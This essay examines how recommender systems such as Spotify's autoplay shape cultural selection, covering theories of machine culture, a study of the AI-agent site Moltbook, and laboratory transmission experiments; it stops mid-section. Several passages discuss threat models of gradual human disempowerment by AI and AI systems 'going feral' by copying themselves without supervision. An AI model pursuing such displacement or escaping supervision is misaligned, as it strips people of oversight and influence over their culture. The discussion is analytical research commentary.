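# Human control over the computer systems that select culture

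## How computer systems select culture, and what controlling them means

People now get much of their music, writing and video through recommender systems, software that chooses and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what that user will do. Streaming services use recommenders to pick the next song, social media companies to order posts, and online shops to suggest books. Editors, broadcasters, critics and friends once made nearly all of these selections, and they still make some. The selections are part of a wider process called cultural selection, in which some songs, ideas, styles and practices spread while others fade. Delegation, the transfer of these selections from people to software, raises the question of whether people can still direct, correct or refuse the cultural changes that follow.

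### One song, two routes

The song "Strange", by the American trio Galaxie 500, has reached listeners both ways. Rough Trade, a British independent label, released it in October 1989 on the album *On Fire*. Six days earlier, BBC Radio 1 had broadcast a session the band recorded for the disc jockey John Peel, according to the archive site Past Daily. Rock and Roll Globe's *Galaxie 500’s On Fire At 30* describes how the album spread in the United States through fanzines and student disc jockeys on the air at three in the morning. Critics ranked it 31st in the *Village Voice* poll for the year, but The A.V. Club's *The slow and steady perfection of Galaxie 500’s On Fire* reports that the band's sales fell far short of its critical success.

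All of these people and institutions were gatekeepers who decided which works reached an audience. None of them made "Strange" the band's signature song. An interviewer for *Spin* singled it out in December 1989, in a piece that Spin (2019) later put online, as "a lush, isolated journal entry from the other side". But the single from the album was "Blue Thunder", and the band didn't play "Strange" in either of its two Peel sessions. The drummer, Damon Krukowski, wrote in *On Fire Revisited* (2016) that he never thought the song came together and that it could still make him cringe.

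On Spotify, "Strange" now has far more streams than anything else Galaxie 500 recorded. Krukowski put the number at roughly ten times that of the songs on either side of it on the album, in a post that the fan site A Head Full of Wishes quotes in *The Portable Galaxie 500* (2026). He had asked why on his blog in June 2018, and Glenn McDonald, a Spotify employee with the title "data alchemist", looked into it. According to Stereogum's *Why Is The Obscure B-Side “Harness Your Hopes” Pavement’s Top Song*, McDonald found that the jump began in January 2017, the month Spotify turned autoplay on by default for every listener. Autoplay plays similar songs after the music a listener chose has ended. Krukowski concluded, in a passage that the Los Angeles Times reprinted in *Gen X parents, Gen Z kids rejoice* (2024), that the software kept picking "Strange" because it was the Galaxie 500 song most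 like other bands' songs. It is a little faster and louder than the rest, with a steadier beat.

His former bandmate Dean Wareham disagrees. Wareham wrote in October 2025 that "Strange" should have been a single and that its present popularity proves it: "The song found its audience." Both accounts can be partly right, since liking alone does not explain why a song from 1989 took off in one particular month of 2017, and listeners still had to let it run once autoplay started it. "Harness Your Hopes", a forgotten B-side by the band Pavement, also took off in 2017. It was not among the popular tracks on the band's Spotify page until that year, when it jumped to the top. Subscribers to a Galaxie 500 mailing list, who hardly need software to find the band, ranked "Strange" only fifth across five years of surveys. Still, the evidence is thin. McDonald worked from data that outsiders cannot see,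 and he wanted to examine more cases before judging autoplay's effects in general. Spotify confirmed his statements to Stereogum and would say nothing more.

### Where recommenders enter cultural evolution

A framework for cases like this one comes from Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, in *Machine culture*, a 2023 article by fifteen researchers in fields from anthropology to computer science. They define culture as information that can affect people's behaviour and that people acquire from one another. A tune is culture in this sense, and so is a recipe or a way of voting. Culture changes over time through three processes:

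- Variation is the existence of different cultural traits in a population. Galaxie 500 added to it by writing a song.
- Transmission is the passing of traits from one person to another, through teaching, observation or a recording.
- Selection is the process by which some traits become more common and others rarer, because people adopt them at different rates.

Older technologies also disturbed these processes. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of Europe between 1300 and 1600, when gunpowder brought new variation in warfare, the printing press changed transmission, and a revived interest in the Classical world changed what people selected. They argue that in "machine culture", intelligent machines now act on all three processes at once. The program AlphaGo introduced Go moves that human players then built on. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to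 read and write ordinary language, pass on knowledge as a teacher might. Recommenders mainly affect selection and transmission, both directly, by showing a user one item instead of another, and indirectly, by suggesting whom to follow or befriend, which changes whom the user learns from.

On this account, recommenders add no variation of their own. That is true of the software but less true of the people who make things to suit it. According to the same article, creators anticipate what will get the widest distribution and adjust their work. A band that learned the apparent lesson of "Strange" would write steadier, more ordinary songs, and selection would then influence variation.

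Much of what recommenders do has a human precedent. People have always copied what is popular and taken advice from others who share their tastes, and software that ranks by popularity or matches similar users automates these habits. A bias towards the popular is therefore poor evidence that machines have changed anything. The more important questions are whether software strengthens this bias and who can adjust it. Brinkmann and colleagues label their table of likely effects "tentative conjectures", so their framework is best read as a guide to which effects to investigate.

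### How a recommender works

The first social media feeds needed no prediction because they listed posts with the newest at the top. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms* says an advantage of this design is that users always know why they are seeing an item. Recommenders give up some of this clarity to choose from very large collections. Their general design is known, though. Several institutes have published outlines that agree on the main steps, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding social media recommendation algorithms* objects to treating recommenders as black boxes too complicated to understand.

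The software cannot evaluate every item closely for every user, so it begins with a quick, rough pass that cuts the collection down to a set of candidates. YouTube's first pass reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. There are two common ways to find candidates. Content filtering looks for items with the same attributes as those a user already chose, so a buyer of running shoes sees other running gear. Collaborative filtering looks for people with overlapping histories. If two users have liked the same films and albums, the software may offer one of them a book that the other enjoyed, even though the book doesn't resemble a film or an album.

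Next, a model predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Spotify, for instance, represents every track, artist and listener as a point in a mathematical space, where closeness represents similarity. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The art and science of recommender systems* compares this to the way language software places "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "tree". The system then uses the predictions to calculate a score, a single number that the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes as the value of showing this item to this user in this context.

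A system's objective is the quantity that its operator built it to increase, and it determines what kind of value the system measures and for whom. The objective is usually some form of engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies, likes and time spent. It turns a commercial or cultural aim into a score that the system can calculate. The ranking ignores anything that does not affect this score, however much it may matter to listeners or musicians.

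Moderation removes forbidden items, typically before the software gathers any candidates, and a later stage often reorders part of the ranked list to serve secondary aims, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) explains. The system then records how the user responds, such as by playing, skipping or saving a song or closing the app, and learns from it. At Spotify, these signals update the listener's "taste profile" and also help train the recommendation engine for everyone, according to Spotify's *Humans + Machines*.

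This last step makes a recommender partly a cause of the tastes it measures, in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first comes from how plays are counted. Suppose two songs are equally appealing, so that three in ten people who hear either one play it to the end. If the software plays the first song to 10,000 people and the second to 100, it will record 3,000 completed plays for the first and 30 for the second. Dividing completed plays by hearings shows that the songs are equally appealing. But if an engineer treats the totals as popularity, and lets popularity raise the next round of scores, the software will widen a gap that it created.

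The other way is a change in listeners' taste. People cannot come to love a song they never hear, and those who first hear a band through one track tend to treat that track as typical of the band. Dividing plays by hearings does not correct for this, because their taste has really changed. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, state that algorithms that filter and prioritise content actively shape preferences as well as responding to them. For music, Born (2022), in *Recommender systems as cultural technologies*, argues that recommenders help form taste across whole populations and over time, so studying their effect on one listener at a time will miss much of it.

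It is harder to say how strong the effect is. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes modelling work from 2021 in which a recommender that matched content to a user's opinions made those opinions more extreme, which then raised engagement and sped up the cycle. The result shows that such a loop can escalate under a model's assumptions, but real users also have friends, moods and other sources of news. Born makes a related criticism of her own field, arguing that scholars who infer a platform's picture of its users from its design risk mistaking that picture for what people actually do with the service.

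### Three meanings of control

Complaints that people have lost control to algorithms can refer to different kinds of control. Personal control is a user's power over what a system shows them. Operator control is the power of the organisation running a system over what the system selects. Collective control is a public's power, through institutions or shared practice, over what circulates in its culture.

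The autoplay preset shows that people can control their own listening without changing a song's public standing. Any listener could turn autoplay off, though few people change a preset, and Spotify's guide to its recommendations, updated in March 2026, still lists the switch. But a listener who turned it off would still find "Strange" at the top of the band's page, because other people's plays had put it there.

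Spotify had the power to set the preset for everyone and used it. But according to Krukowski, McDonald credited him with pinpointing something the company had not realised. Spotify could therefore change the rule at will, but it did not foresee what the rule would do to a particular band. Maria Eriksson, who co-wrote a book on Spotify, told Stereogum she doubted that even the company's engineers could always explain the system's recommendations.

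Krukowski's own worry was about collective control. He objected that a single company held so much power over music and exercised it through engineering decisions. It did not trouble him much that autoplay had rearranged his band's top songs. More switches for individual listeners would not answer his objection, nor would better forecasting inside Spotify.

### Compared with what?

Nobody has ever steered culture as a whole, so people cannot have lost that kind of control. Some researchers go further and describe cultural improvement as the work of a "hidden hand", with useful practices accumulating although no one understands them. Their favourite example is manioc, a poisonous tuber that the Tukanoan people of Amazonia make safe by a long procedure that includes a two-day wait. Lewens replies in *Cultural selection*, a 2024 book on the philosophy of biology, that blind copying cannot explain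 how anyone arrived at the procedure in the first place. People must also have learned judiciously, acted on purpose and liked fermented food. Lewens's correction restores human judgement at many points in the process without putting anyone in charge of the whole.

Institutions give culture some direction. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes schools, journals and courts as filters that authorise some variants over others, and notes that established practices are hard to change once other practices depend on them. Societies do sometimes change them deliberately, as when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, but most of culture has never been planned.

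The fair baseline for judging recommenders therefore has two parts. One is the dispersed choice of audiences, in which great numbers of people pick, copy, ignore and misuse what they find, without any common rule. Born recalls the TB-303, a machine that Roland sold from 1981 as a bass accompanist for solo guitarists. It failed and ended up selling cheaply in second-hand shops, where a penniless Chicago trio called Phuture found one. They twisted its knobs in ways the designers had not planned, made *Acid Trax* in 1987 and helped to define a new genre of dance music. Born asks whether an opaque recommender leaves users less room for that kind of invention. If it does, people have lost something real, even though nobody controlled the selection of culture before.

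The other part is accountable choice by human gatekeepers, including editorial curation, in which people employed to judge works select them. People can identify these gatekeepers, ask for their reasons, argue with them and sometimes replace them. Gatekeepers also make mistakes. Stephen Malkmus, Pavement's singer, kept "Harness Your Hopes" off an album in 1997 because a tape edit sounded wrong to him, and no one in the band told him otherwise. "I'm just saying that's my mistake," he told Stereogum. A recommender later brought the song a large audience. The Los Angeles Times reported that by May 2024 it had 148 million plays on Spotify and a gold record.

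The old gatekeepers did not formally answer to the public either. In a radio interview from the summer of 1989, Galaxie 500 joked that the English press was explaining to them what their own album meant (transcribed by A Head Full of Wishes in *Galaxie 500 radio interview from summer 1989*, 2026). But there were many gatekeepers, they disagreed, and each could explain a decision. When selection is handed to software, people lose control to the extent that there are fewer independent judgements, or no person who can explain and reverse one.

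When a computer system takes over the selection of culture, the size of the effect may depend on the kind of system. A narrow system selects by one fixed objective and ignores whatever that objective leaves out. A broadly sensitive system can take into account any relevant consideration, including ones nobody listed in advance. A thoughtful disc jockey might select this way, and language models may come to do so.

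For either kind, whether people keep control depends partly on who sets the goal, what the system can take into account, who can correct it, and whether anyone can undo its effects. Spotify set the goal for autoplay in 2017. As McDonald explained it, the software compared songs by how they sounded, not by whether a song was typical of the band or whether its makers thought it was any good. Listeners could correct their own settings, and Spotify could correct everyone's. Undoing the effects is hardest. Spotify could turn autoplay off by default again, but people who learned of Galaxie 500 through "Strange" would still think of it as the band's song, and their plays would still count towards its place at the top of the page.

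## The argument that machine selection takes culture out of human hands

Spotify's autoplay made "Strange" more popular than Galaxie 500's other songs, but people wrote the song, and its success still depended on people listening to it. Some writers expect people to do less of both. They argue that once machines produce culture, choose among the results and pass them on to other machines, culture can evolve in directions that nobody chose and that don't benefit people. If they are right, giving Spotify's software a better objective would not be enough to keep culture under human control.

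### Blackmore's third replicator

In her 2010 essay *Temes*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore described human culture as the second of three evolutionary processes on Earth. Genes came first. Human ancestors then began to imitate one another, passing songs, skills and habits from person to person. Blackmore calls anything that spreads by imitation a meme, a word that the biologist Richard Dawkins coined. Genes and memes are both replicators, meaning information that living things or machines copy. She proposed that computers were now giving rise to a third kind of replicator, which she named temes, short for technological memes.

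Her case rests on three premises:

1. Information evolves when copies of it vary and only some of them go on to produce further copies. Nobody has to intend the result.
2. This process favours whatever is best at producing copies, whether or not it benefits the people or machines that do the copying.
3. Machines already copy information, and they are starting to vary and select it as well.

She concludes that a form of culture can evolve that serves neither human genes nor human beings.

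The idea that copying need not benefit the copier comes from Blackmore's account of memes, which she compares to parasites that gradually became partners of their hosts. In her account, imitation favoured better imitators, and human ancestors evolved large brains that took a great deal of energy to run. Genes had built those brains, which then became copying machinery for memes. Computers are products of memes, and she thinks they are becoming copying machinery for temes, which makes people "stepping stones from one replicator to the next". Her *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, a summary on her website, adds that temes still depend on people, but that people would become redundant if the machines could reproduce themselves.

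In 2010 she had little evidence for the premise about machines. Her main example was the search engine, which assembles a new set of pages for each request. She conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting, and she guessed that the share machines handled alone was tiny but growing. This part of her argument looks stronger now that language models write enormous quantities of text and recommenders determine how much of it anyone sees.

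The argument has a gap, because software can select on grounds that people supply. A search engine ranks pages partly by the links people have made and the searches they have typed. For culture to stop serving people, machines would have to select on grounds that no longer depended on what people like or what an operator wants. Blackmore herself acknowledged this when a reader praised the internet for helping him find information. She replied that he was still the one wanting and choosing it, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems did similar searches for purposes of their own.

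She told another reader that nobody can gain control over such a vast process from the inside. Her premises don't support a claim that strong. Swedes were inside their own culture when they changed which side of the road they drove on, and people may only ever have controlled culture one practice at a time.

### The argument without replicators

Many people who study culture reject the idea of replicators. The philosopher John Wilkins, who had once believed firmly in memes and wrote his first papers about them, answered an earlier version of Blackmore's argument in *New Scientist* with *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009). He objects that the idea of a replicator generalises from genes, which have a digital structure that cells copy accurately, and that culture contains very little of this kind. Dawkins had given the example of people copying one another in wearing a baseball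 cap backwards, and Wilkins asks how many degrees the cap must be turned to count as "backwards".

Even DNA does not copy itself. It needs a cell, an environment and a whole cycle of development to reproduce. Wilkins recalls watching someone isolate DNA for a school project, and it just sat in its test tube and slowly broke down. He therefore prefers the term "reproducer", which he takes from the philosopher James Griesemer. A reproducer is a material thing that its parents cause to exist and that resembles them more than it resembles others of its kind.

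Blackmore's conclusion still holds after this change. Under the biologist Richard Lewontin's widely used conditions, natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some individuals leave more offspring than others. It doesn't require replicators. Wilkins accepts that this applies to machines: "If we make reproducers, then they will evolve too." Digital files might even meet the stricter definition, since copies of a recording can be identical, although a style of singing is still copied as inexactly as the baseball cap.

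If the thing that reproduces is an entire working system, then machine culture is not independent of people, because that system includes those who build the data centres, pay for the electricity, write the text that models learn from and click on the results. The roboticist Alan Winfield gave an example of this dependence in a comment on Blackmore's essay. A group of robots in his laboratory in Bristol imitate one another's behaviour imperfectly, and each robot selects which of the behaviours it has observed to repeat. No human takes part in this copying, variation and selection, but the robots' batteries last only about an hour and a half.

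So it matters less whether machines have started a new kind of evolution than how much culture would still need people.

### Culture that needs human carriers

A more recent version of the argument centres on that dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover by AI. People have some explicit control over these systems, such as votes and purchases, and some implicit control, because the systems don't work without them. An economy needs workers, and a culture needs people to make things, remember them and pass them on. As AI systems replace people in these roles, both kinds of control weaken.

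Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, spelled out the cultural part of its argument in a talk he later published as *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026). It begins in southern Africa in 1856, when a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the grave and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and within a year or so about 40,000 people had starved. As far as Kulveit can tell, nobody holds the belief today. He infers that there has been a limit to how harmful ideas could be to the people who held them, because an idea that destroyed those people would die out too.

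Kulveit compares this to a trade-off in epidemiology. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, which limits how deadly it can become. That limit disappears for a species the virus infects only occasionally while living mainly in another, because the survival of the occasional host makes no difference to its spread. Similarly, ideas that passed mainly between AI systems could harm people without spreading any less. He expects ideas that persuade people to put their resources into spreading them through AI, which he considers more likely than mass self-destruction.

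His early example is from May 2024, when Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The advice came from a joke posted on Reddit eleven years earlier. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. Cooks would never have settled on this recipe. But people wrote both the joke and the article, so the episode shows machines amplifying a human mistake and falls well short of showing a culture that can do without people.

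Two readers raised serious objections in the discussion under *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. One argued that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa brains to spread, so by the same logic they should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. The other pointed out that an idea that doesn't need the Xhosa would evolve without regard to their welfare, which is different from evolving to harm them. That seems right, and it weakens Kulveit's conclusion without refuting it. Ideas that don't need people to spread could still harm them, but how likely that is depends on what else protects people.

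The other objection came from a reader who quoted the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson expects people to remain the main audience for culture even if AI systems make most of it. He argues that people have strong instincts against dying and will own a great deal of wealth, so producers would have to please them and ideas that hurt them would lose out. The reply was that wealth does not protect people from harmful ideas, since very rich people have adopted very odd beliefs and culture helps set the goals that people spend their wealth on.

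Davidson's point is strongest for current recommenders. They do some of the choosing, but people are still the audience, so an idea that killed its audience would die out on Spotify just as it did among the Xhosa. Recommenders can still favour things that are moderately bad for people, because this limit never ruled those out. How much further the danger goes depends on how easily machines can change what people want.

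### A loss that hides itself

In *Memetic Capture* (2026), which builds on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that people might not notice if machines took culture out of their hands. People can tell when they have no work or when their votes have stopped counting, he argues, but culture forms the preferences by which they would judge that something was missing. He lists three ways AI could displace people: by producing culture, by selecting it, and by replacing the friends and mentors with whom people work out what they believe. When AI does the selecting, people keep consuming culture but lose any real say in what spreads, and they feel no loss because their tastes have shifted along with the supply. Kulveit similarly predicts that disempowerment "will probably feel fine."

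It is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim in this form, because Sahoo's definition of memetic capture includes the condition that people can no longer recognise what has happened to them. Complaints would show only that capture is incomplete, and contentment is what capture would be expected to produce. One could condemn schools, churches and the printing press by the same reasoning, since they all changed what people wanted.

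Sahoo does not stick to this strict version. He proposes an index of human influence over culture, and argues that regular measurement would stop the damage from spreading undetected for long. That can only work if someone who grew up in the culture can still see the loss. As his main precedent, he writes that recommenders on social media radicalised politics and eroded trust within a decade, but he cites works from 2014, which is too early to show what happened over most of that decade. And if he is right about the harm, it was not hidden, since people have complained about it for years.

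A more modest claim is easier to defend. When a system has influenced people's tastes, their satisfaction with it is weak evidence that they have lost nothing. Researchers can look for other evidence:

- They can assign people to different feeds at random and compare what those people come to want.
- They can use records from before the change, as Glenn McDonald did when he dated the rise of "Strange".
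- They can ask people for their opinion again after some time away from the system.

The modest claim could be false. If people with and without machine selection still wanted the same things after years, there would be no hidden change to worry about. If their wants diverged, researchers would still have to judge whether the new ones were worse, using a standard that itself came from some culture. That difficulty applies to every cultural change, and it doesn't prevent researchers from detecting one.

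### Breeders and blind selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that people have directed a good deal of evolution, which the argument so far has treated as something that happens to them. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher who argued that natural selection would make advanced AI systems selfish and hungry for power. They reply that Lewontin's conditions can be met no matter who does the selecting. Wolves and dogs both meet them, but dog breeders have favoured meek, obedient animals and stopped aggressive ones from reproducing, so selection has often produced the opposite of selfishness.

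The reply also applies to Blackmore, who concludes from the fact that something evolves that it need not serve people. Whether it does depends on who selects, and for what. Boudry and Friederich think it gratuitous to say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, since breeders simply like floppy ears. They think the same about much of culture. The idea of selfish memes helps to explain superstitions and earworms, which spread while nobody is thinking about them, but it explains much less about legal systems or musical instruments, which people have deliberately revised. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this growing role for foresight the "de-Darwinizing" of culture.

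Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test the music on Spotify is domesticated, since the company sets the rules of selection. But Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, and give the example of dogs bred to fight. In Spotify's case, a single company also controls the selection, which troubled Damon Krukowski.

Breeders also do not always foresee the results of their choices. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. Spotify's autoplay looks like unconscious selection. A narrow system will tend to have unintended effects, because it resembles a breeder who measures a single trait. The operator chooses that trait, but nobody watches what happens to the others.

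Competition could make things worse, since companies that compete for attention may produce a culture that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often coincided with greater safety. Flying became safer because passengers cared about accidents, regulators set standards and courts made airlines pay. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security, and the settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Culture may not have comparable pressures. When tastes narrow, investigators have no crash to trace to a faulty part, and customers won't object if Sahoo is even partly right.

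Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could become dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision. They add that intelligent systems would more probably plan their own development than leave it to blind selection. This may be true, but it only addresses the worry that selection would be blind. Humans would have no more control over a culture that machines selected with foresight, for their own purposes, than over one they selected blindly.

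### A culture that already drifts

All these warnings assume that people have something to lose. Kulveit and colleagues start by claiming that today's societal systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, though they don't mean that the systems are just. Even this is doubtful for culture. The need for human carriers ended the cattle-killing prophecy only after tens of thousands of people had starved, and it did not eliminate ideologies that direct harm at outsiders, which Kulveit says tend to survive. But his argument still works if we assume only that this need limits how much a culture can harm its own carriers. That limit is worth keeping, even if it has always allowed a great deal of cruelty.

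The economist Robin Hanson, in *Our Big Oops*, thinks most of that limit has already gone, for reasons unrelated to AI. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of health, wealth and peace, cultures now rarely die out. People also admire activists who change norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a society last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, meaning change that selection no longer corrects.

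*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* limits its claim to norms and status markers. These are hard for one person to change alone, so selection has to work on whole societies. The paper sets aside songs and technology, which people can vary and compare within a society. It argues that drift in norms and status markers has lowered fertility, and that innovation will stop as the population falls. It estimates that the remaining progress will equal a little over half a century's worth at earlier rates.

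Hanson and Kulveit both think that the need for its carriers to survive used to keep culture within bounds. Kulveit fears that AI will remove this constraint, while Hanson believes that prosperity has already removed most of it and hopes that AI could restore it. He reasons that digital minds would be quick to make, so their wages would fall to subsistence level, and those with unsuccessful cultures would again succumb to poverty and war. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes to let capitalism shape the cultures of AIs. He would neither protect AIs from the market nor force them to keep human values, and he considers such controls a neglected drawback of AI safety.

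One of Hanson's readers asked why anybody would want AI cultures to be more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. The reader also noticed that "adaptive" had several meanings. It could describe a culture that spreads well, a culture whose members have many children, or an AI that makes money for its owner. I find no answer to this in Hanson's proposal.

Stronger selection would produce cultures that last, but not necessarily ones that suit people or that people would choose. His diagnosis is more useful than his remedy. Still, he asserts the trends more than he measures them, and falling fertility has many possible causes. If he is right about norms, handing selection to machines would replace one process that people don't control with another, and the new one might be easier to adjust because somebody writes its objective.

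### A site whose users are machines

Until recently, nobody could observe selection without a human audience on any scale. In January 2026, Moltbook opened as a discussion site modelled on Reddit. Only AI agents can post, comment and vote on it. The agents are programs that run on language models and act without step-by-step instructions. People own them and may watch. In *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, Li, Han and Zhang (2026) used ten weeks of the site's public records, with about 2.4 million posts and 175,000 agents, to find out whether the agents have tastes that a recommender can learn.

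They trained nine recommendation methods on the first nine weeks of activity, then tested how well each predicted which forums an agent would join in the tenth week, excluding forums the agent had already used. The simplest serious method recommended the busiest forums to everyone, and 4.4 per cent of agents joined at least one of its top ten. A method that looked for forums with overlapping membership did about equally well, at 4.5 per cent. One that built a profile of each agent's preferences reached 3.1 per cent. It did worst for the most active agents, although it had the most information about them.

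Many agents also have a short persona description, which might mention an interest in cryptocurrency. Recommendations based on these descriptions alone succeeded for only 0.4 per cent of agents. Li and colleagues found that predictions on Moltbook did not get worse as the data aged, over gaps of up to four weeks, whereas predictions on sites for people usually do because tastes change. Counting the votes that agents gave one another raised the success rate of the popularity method to 9.4 per cent.

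These results suggest that an audience of machines may add little independent judgement. Li and colleagues think one reason could be that many agents run on the same few language models and remember little between sessions. Recommenders are judged partly against the choices that many people make separately. If agents like these made the choices instead, a recommender would have little to follow except what was already popular.

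The evidence for this is slight, however. The nine methods never ran on Moltbook, and the records don't show which forums the agents saw. A forum may have attracted agents because it was prominent, regardless of their preferences. The test also counted only forums that were new to an agent, so it ignored daily returns to the same forum, which would be the clearest sign of a stable taste. One of the four best methods does learn a profile for each agent, so the results don't clearly separate popularity from personal preference.

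People also shape what happens on Moltbook. Human owners set up the agents and can give them interests or tasks in files that the researchers could not see, and the underlying models learned from human writing. The study tracked agents as they moved between forums but did not trace how ideas spread from one agent to another. Kulveit's main prediction remains untested because nobody checked whether ideas that are bad for people spread more easily on Moltbook than among humans.

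## Laboratory cultures with an algorithm in the chain

Moltbook has had only one history, so nobody can say how its forums would have developed with different agents or a different ranking. In a laboratory, researchers can start the same small culture several times and put a machine into only some of the copies. Many researchers use a transmission chain, in which each person receives something from the previous person, works on it and passes it on. These cultures are tiny and last only a few rounds, but they include comparison groups, which real platforms seldom have.

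### Eight histories for the same 48 songs

In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*). The experiment involved no prediction software. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned these people to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero.

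The experiment measured a song's appeal by its share of downloads in the independent group, whose members chose without seeing download counts. The most appealing songs rarely did badly in any world and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Downloads were more unequal across songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's success also varied more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group.

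In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the site listed them by number of downloads, most popular first, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. This list was about the simplest recommender possible. Its designers had complete control over the rule, but no amount of knowledge about the music or the audience could have told them which songs would win. A visitor to any one world would have seen clear winners with plenty of fans, and anyone who judges "Strange" by its present popularity is in the same position.

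The second experiment does not show why the list had this effect. People may have trusted earlier visitors' judgement or just clicked on whatever was at the top. Each person also took part only once, so the researchers could not see whether anyone's taste changed. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it.

### Changing what people see of one another

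If other people's choices can distort a person's own, an operator might reduce the distortion by changing which choices that person sees. Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*. Participants saw 100 blue and green dots for one second and judged which colour was in the majority. They earned money for correct answers. Some also earned a little for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, so they had a reason to hope for that colour but no reason to favour it in their answers. People took part in waves of eight, and in the networked groups each wave saw how the previous one had answered.

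In the first experiment, with 2,400 people, those who worked alone chose the colour they were hoping for 56.2 per cent of the time. Those in networks chose it 61.8 per cent of the time. But the networks also raised accuracy, from 60.8 to 64.6 per cent. Hardy and colleagues explain both effects with one formula for the probability that a person answers "green":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* = *α*(*k* − *n*/2) + *γ* + *β*

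Here *k* of the *n* previous people answered "green", *α* is the weight the person gives to those answers, *γ* is the evidence from the dots, and *β* is the person's bias towards green. Evidence and bias enter the formula in the same way, so passing answers along strengthens both. Hardy and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.232 and the average bias at 0.371. With those values, someone who got no evidence from the dots would choose the colour they hoped for 59 per cent of the time if the previous answers were evenly split, and 74 per cent of the time if seven of the previous eight people had chosen it.

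Their remedy was to adjust the answers that people saw. Software estimated each person's bias, then drew a new sample from the previous wave's eight answers. It gave more weight to answers that were likely from an unbiased person but unlikely from the person who gave them. For instance, a "blue" answer counted for more if it came from someone who hoped for green. The next person might then see that six of eight people had chosen green, rather than seven.

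A second experiment, with 2,464 people, tested the remedy:

| | Chose the hoped-for colour | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary network | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Network with resampling | 54.5% | 62.1% |

Resampling removed most of the extra bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy, even though the software had no access to the right answers. It needed a definition of an unbiased person, which was easy to provide here because equal numbers of people hoped for each colour and their biases cancelled out. For other settings, Hardy and colleagues suggest using the population's average, but somebody must then decide which population counts. A jazz listener whose feed was adjusted towards the average listener's taste would lose much of the music they wanted. Participants did not know whether they were in the resampled group, so the improvement depended entirely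 on control by the operator.

Software can also add to a bias. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) review an experiment in which Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on human judgements that favoured one answer 53 per cent of the time. The network chose that answer 65 per cent of the time. People who then worked with the network went from choosing it 50 per cent of the time to 61 per cent over six blocks of trials, while the bias did not grow in a comparable chain of humans.

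### Whether people keep what a machine finds

Two experiments tested whether a machine's discoveries last in human culture, and their results differed. In both, players moved through a network of points and received a reward or a penalty at each step. The best routes often began with a loss, which people tend to avoid.

In the earlier study, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) recruited 177 people and built 1,600 chains of eight players. An algorithm was the second player in half of the chains. The researchers designed it to accept the losses that people avoid, but tuned it to score about as well as a person overall. Each player watched the previous player's route, without knowing whether a human had chosen it, and then picked a route through the same network.

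On networks where avoiding losses was a mistake, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than players without an algorithm before them. The next person scored about 13 points more, which could have been chance, and people later in the chain gained nothing. People copied fewer moves from the algorithm than from humans with equal scores. Prejudice against machines can't explain this, since they did not know which players were machines. They were also less likely to copy human routes that included large losses.

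In a later experiment, the machines had a much more lasting effect. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, placed 1,155 people in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400 points each. The machines discovered it within five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people in the populations without machines discovered it.

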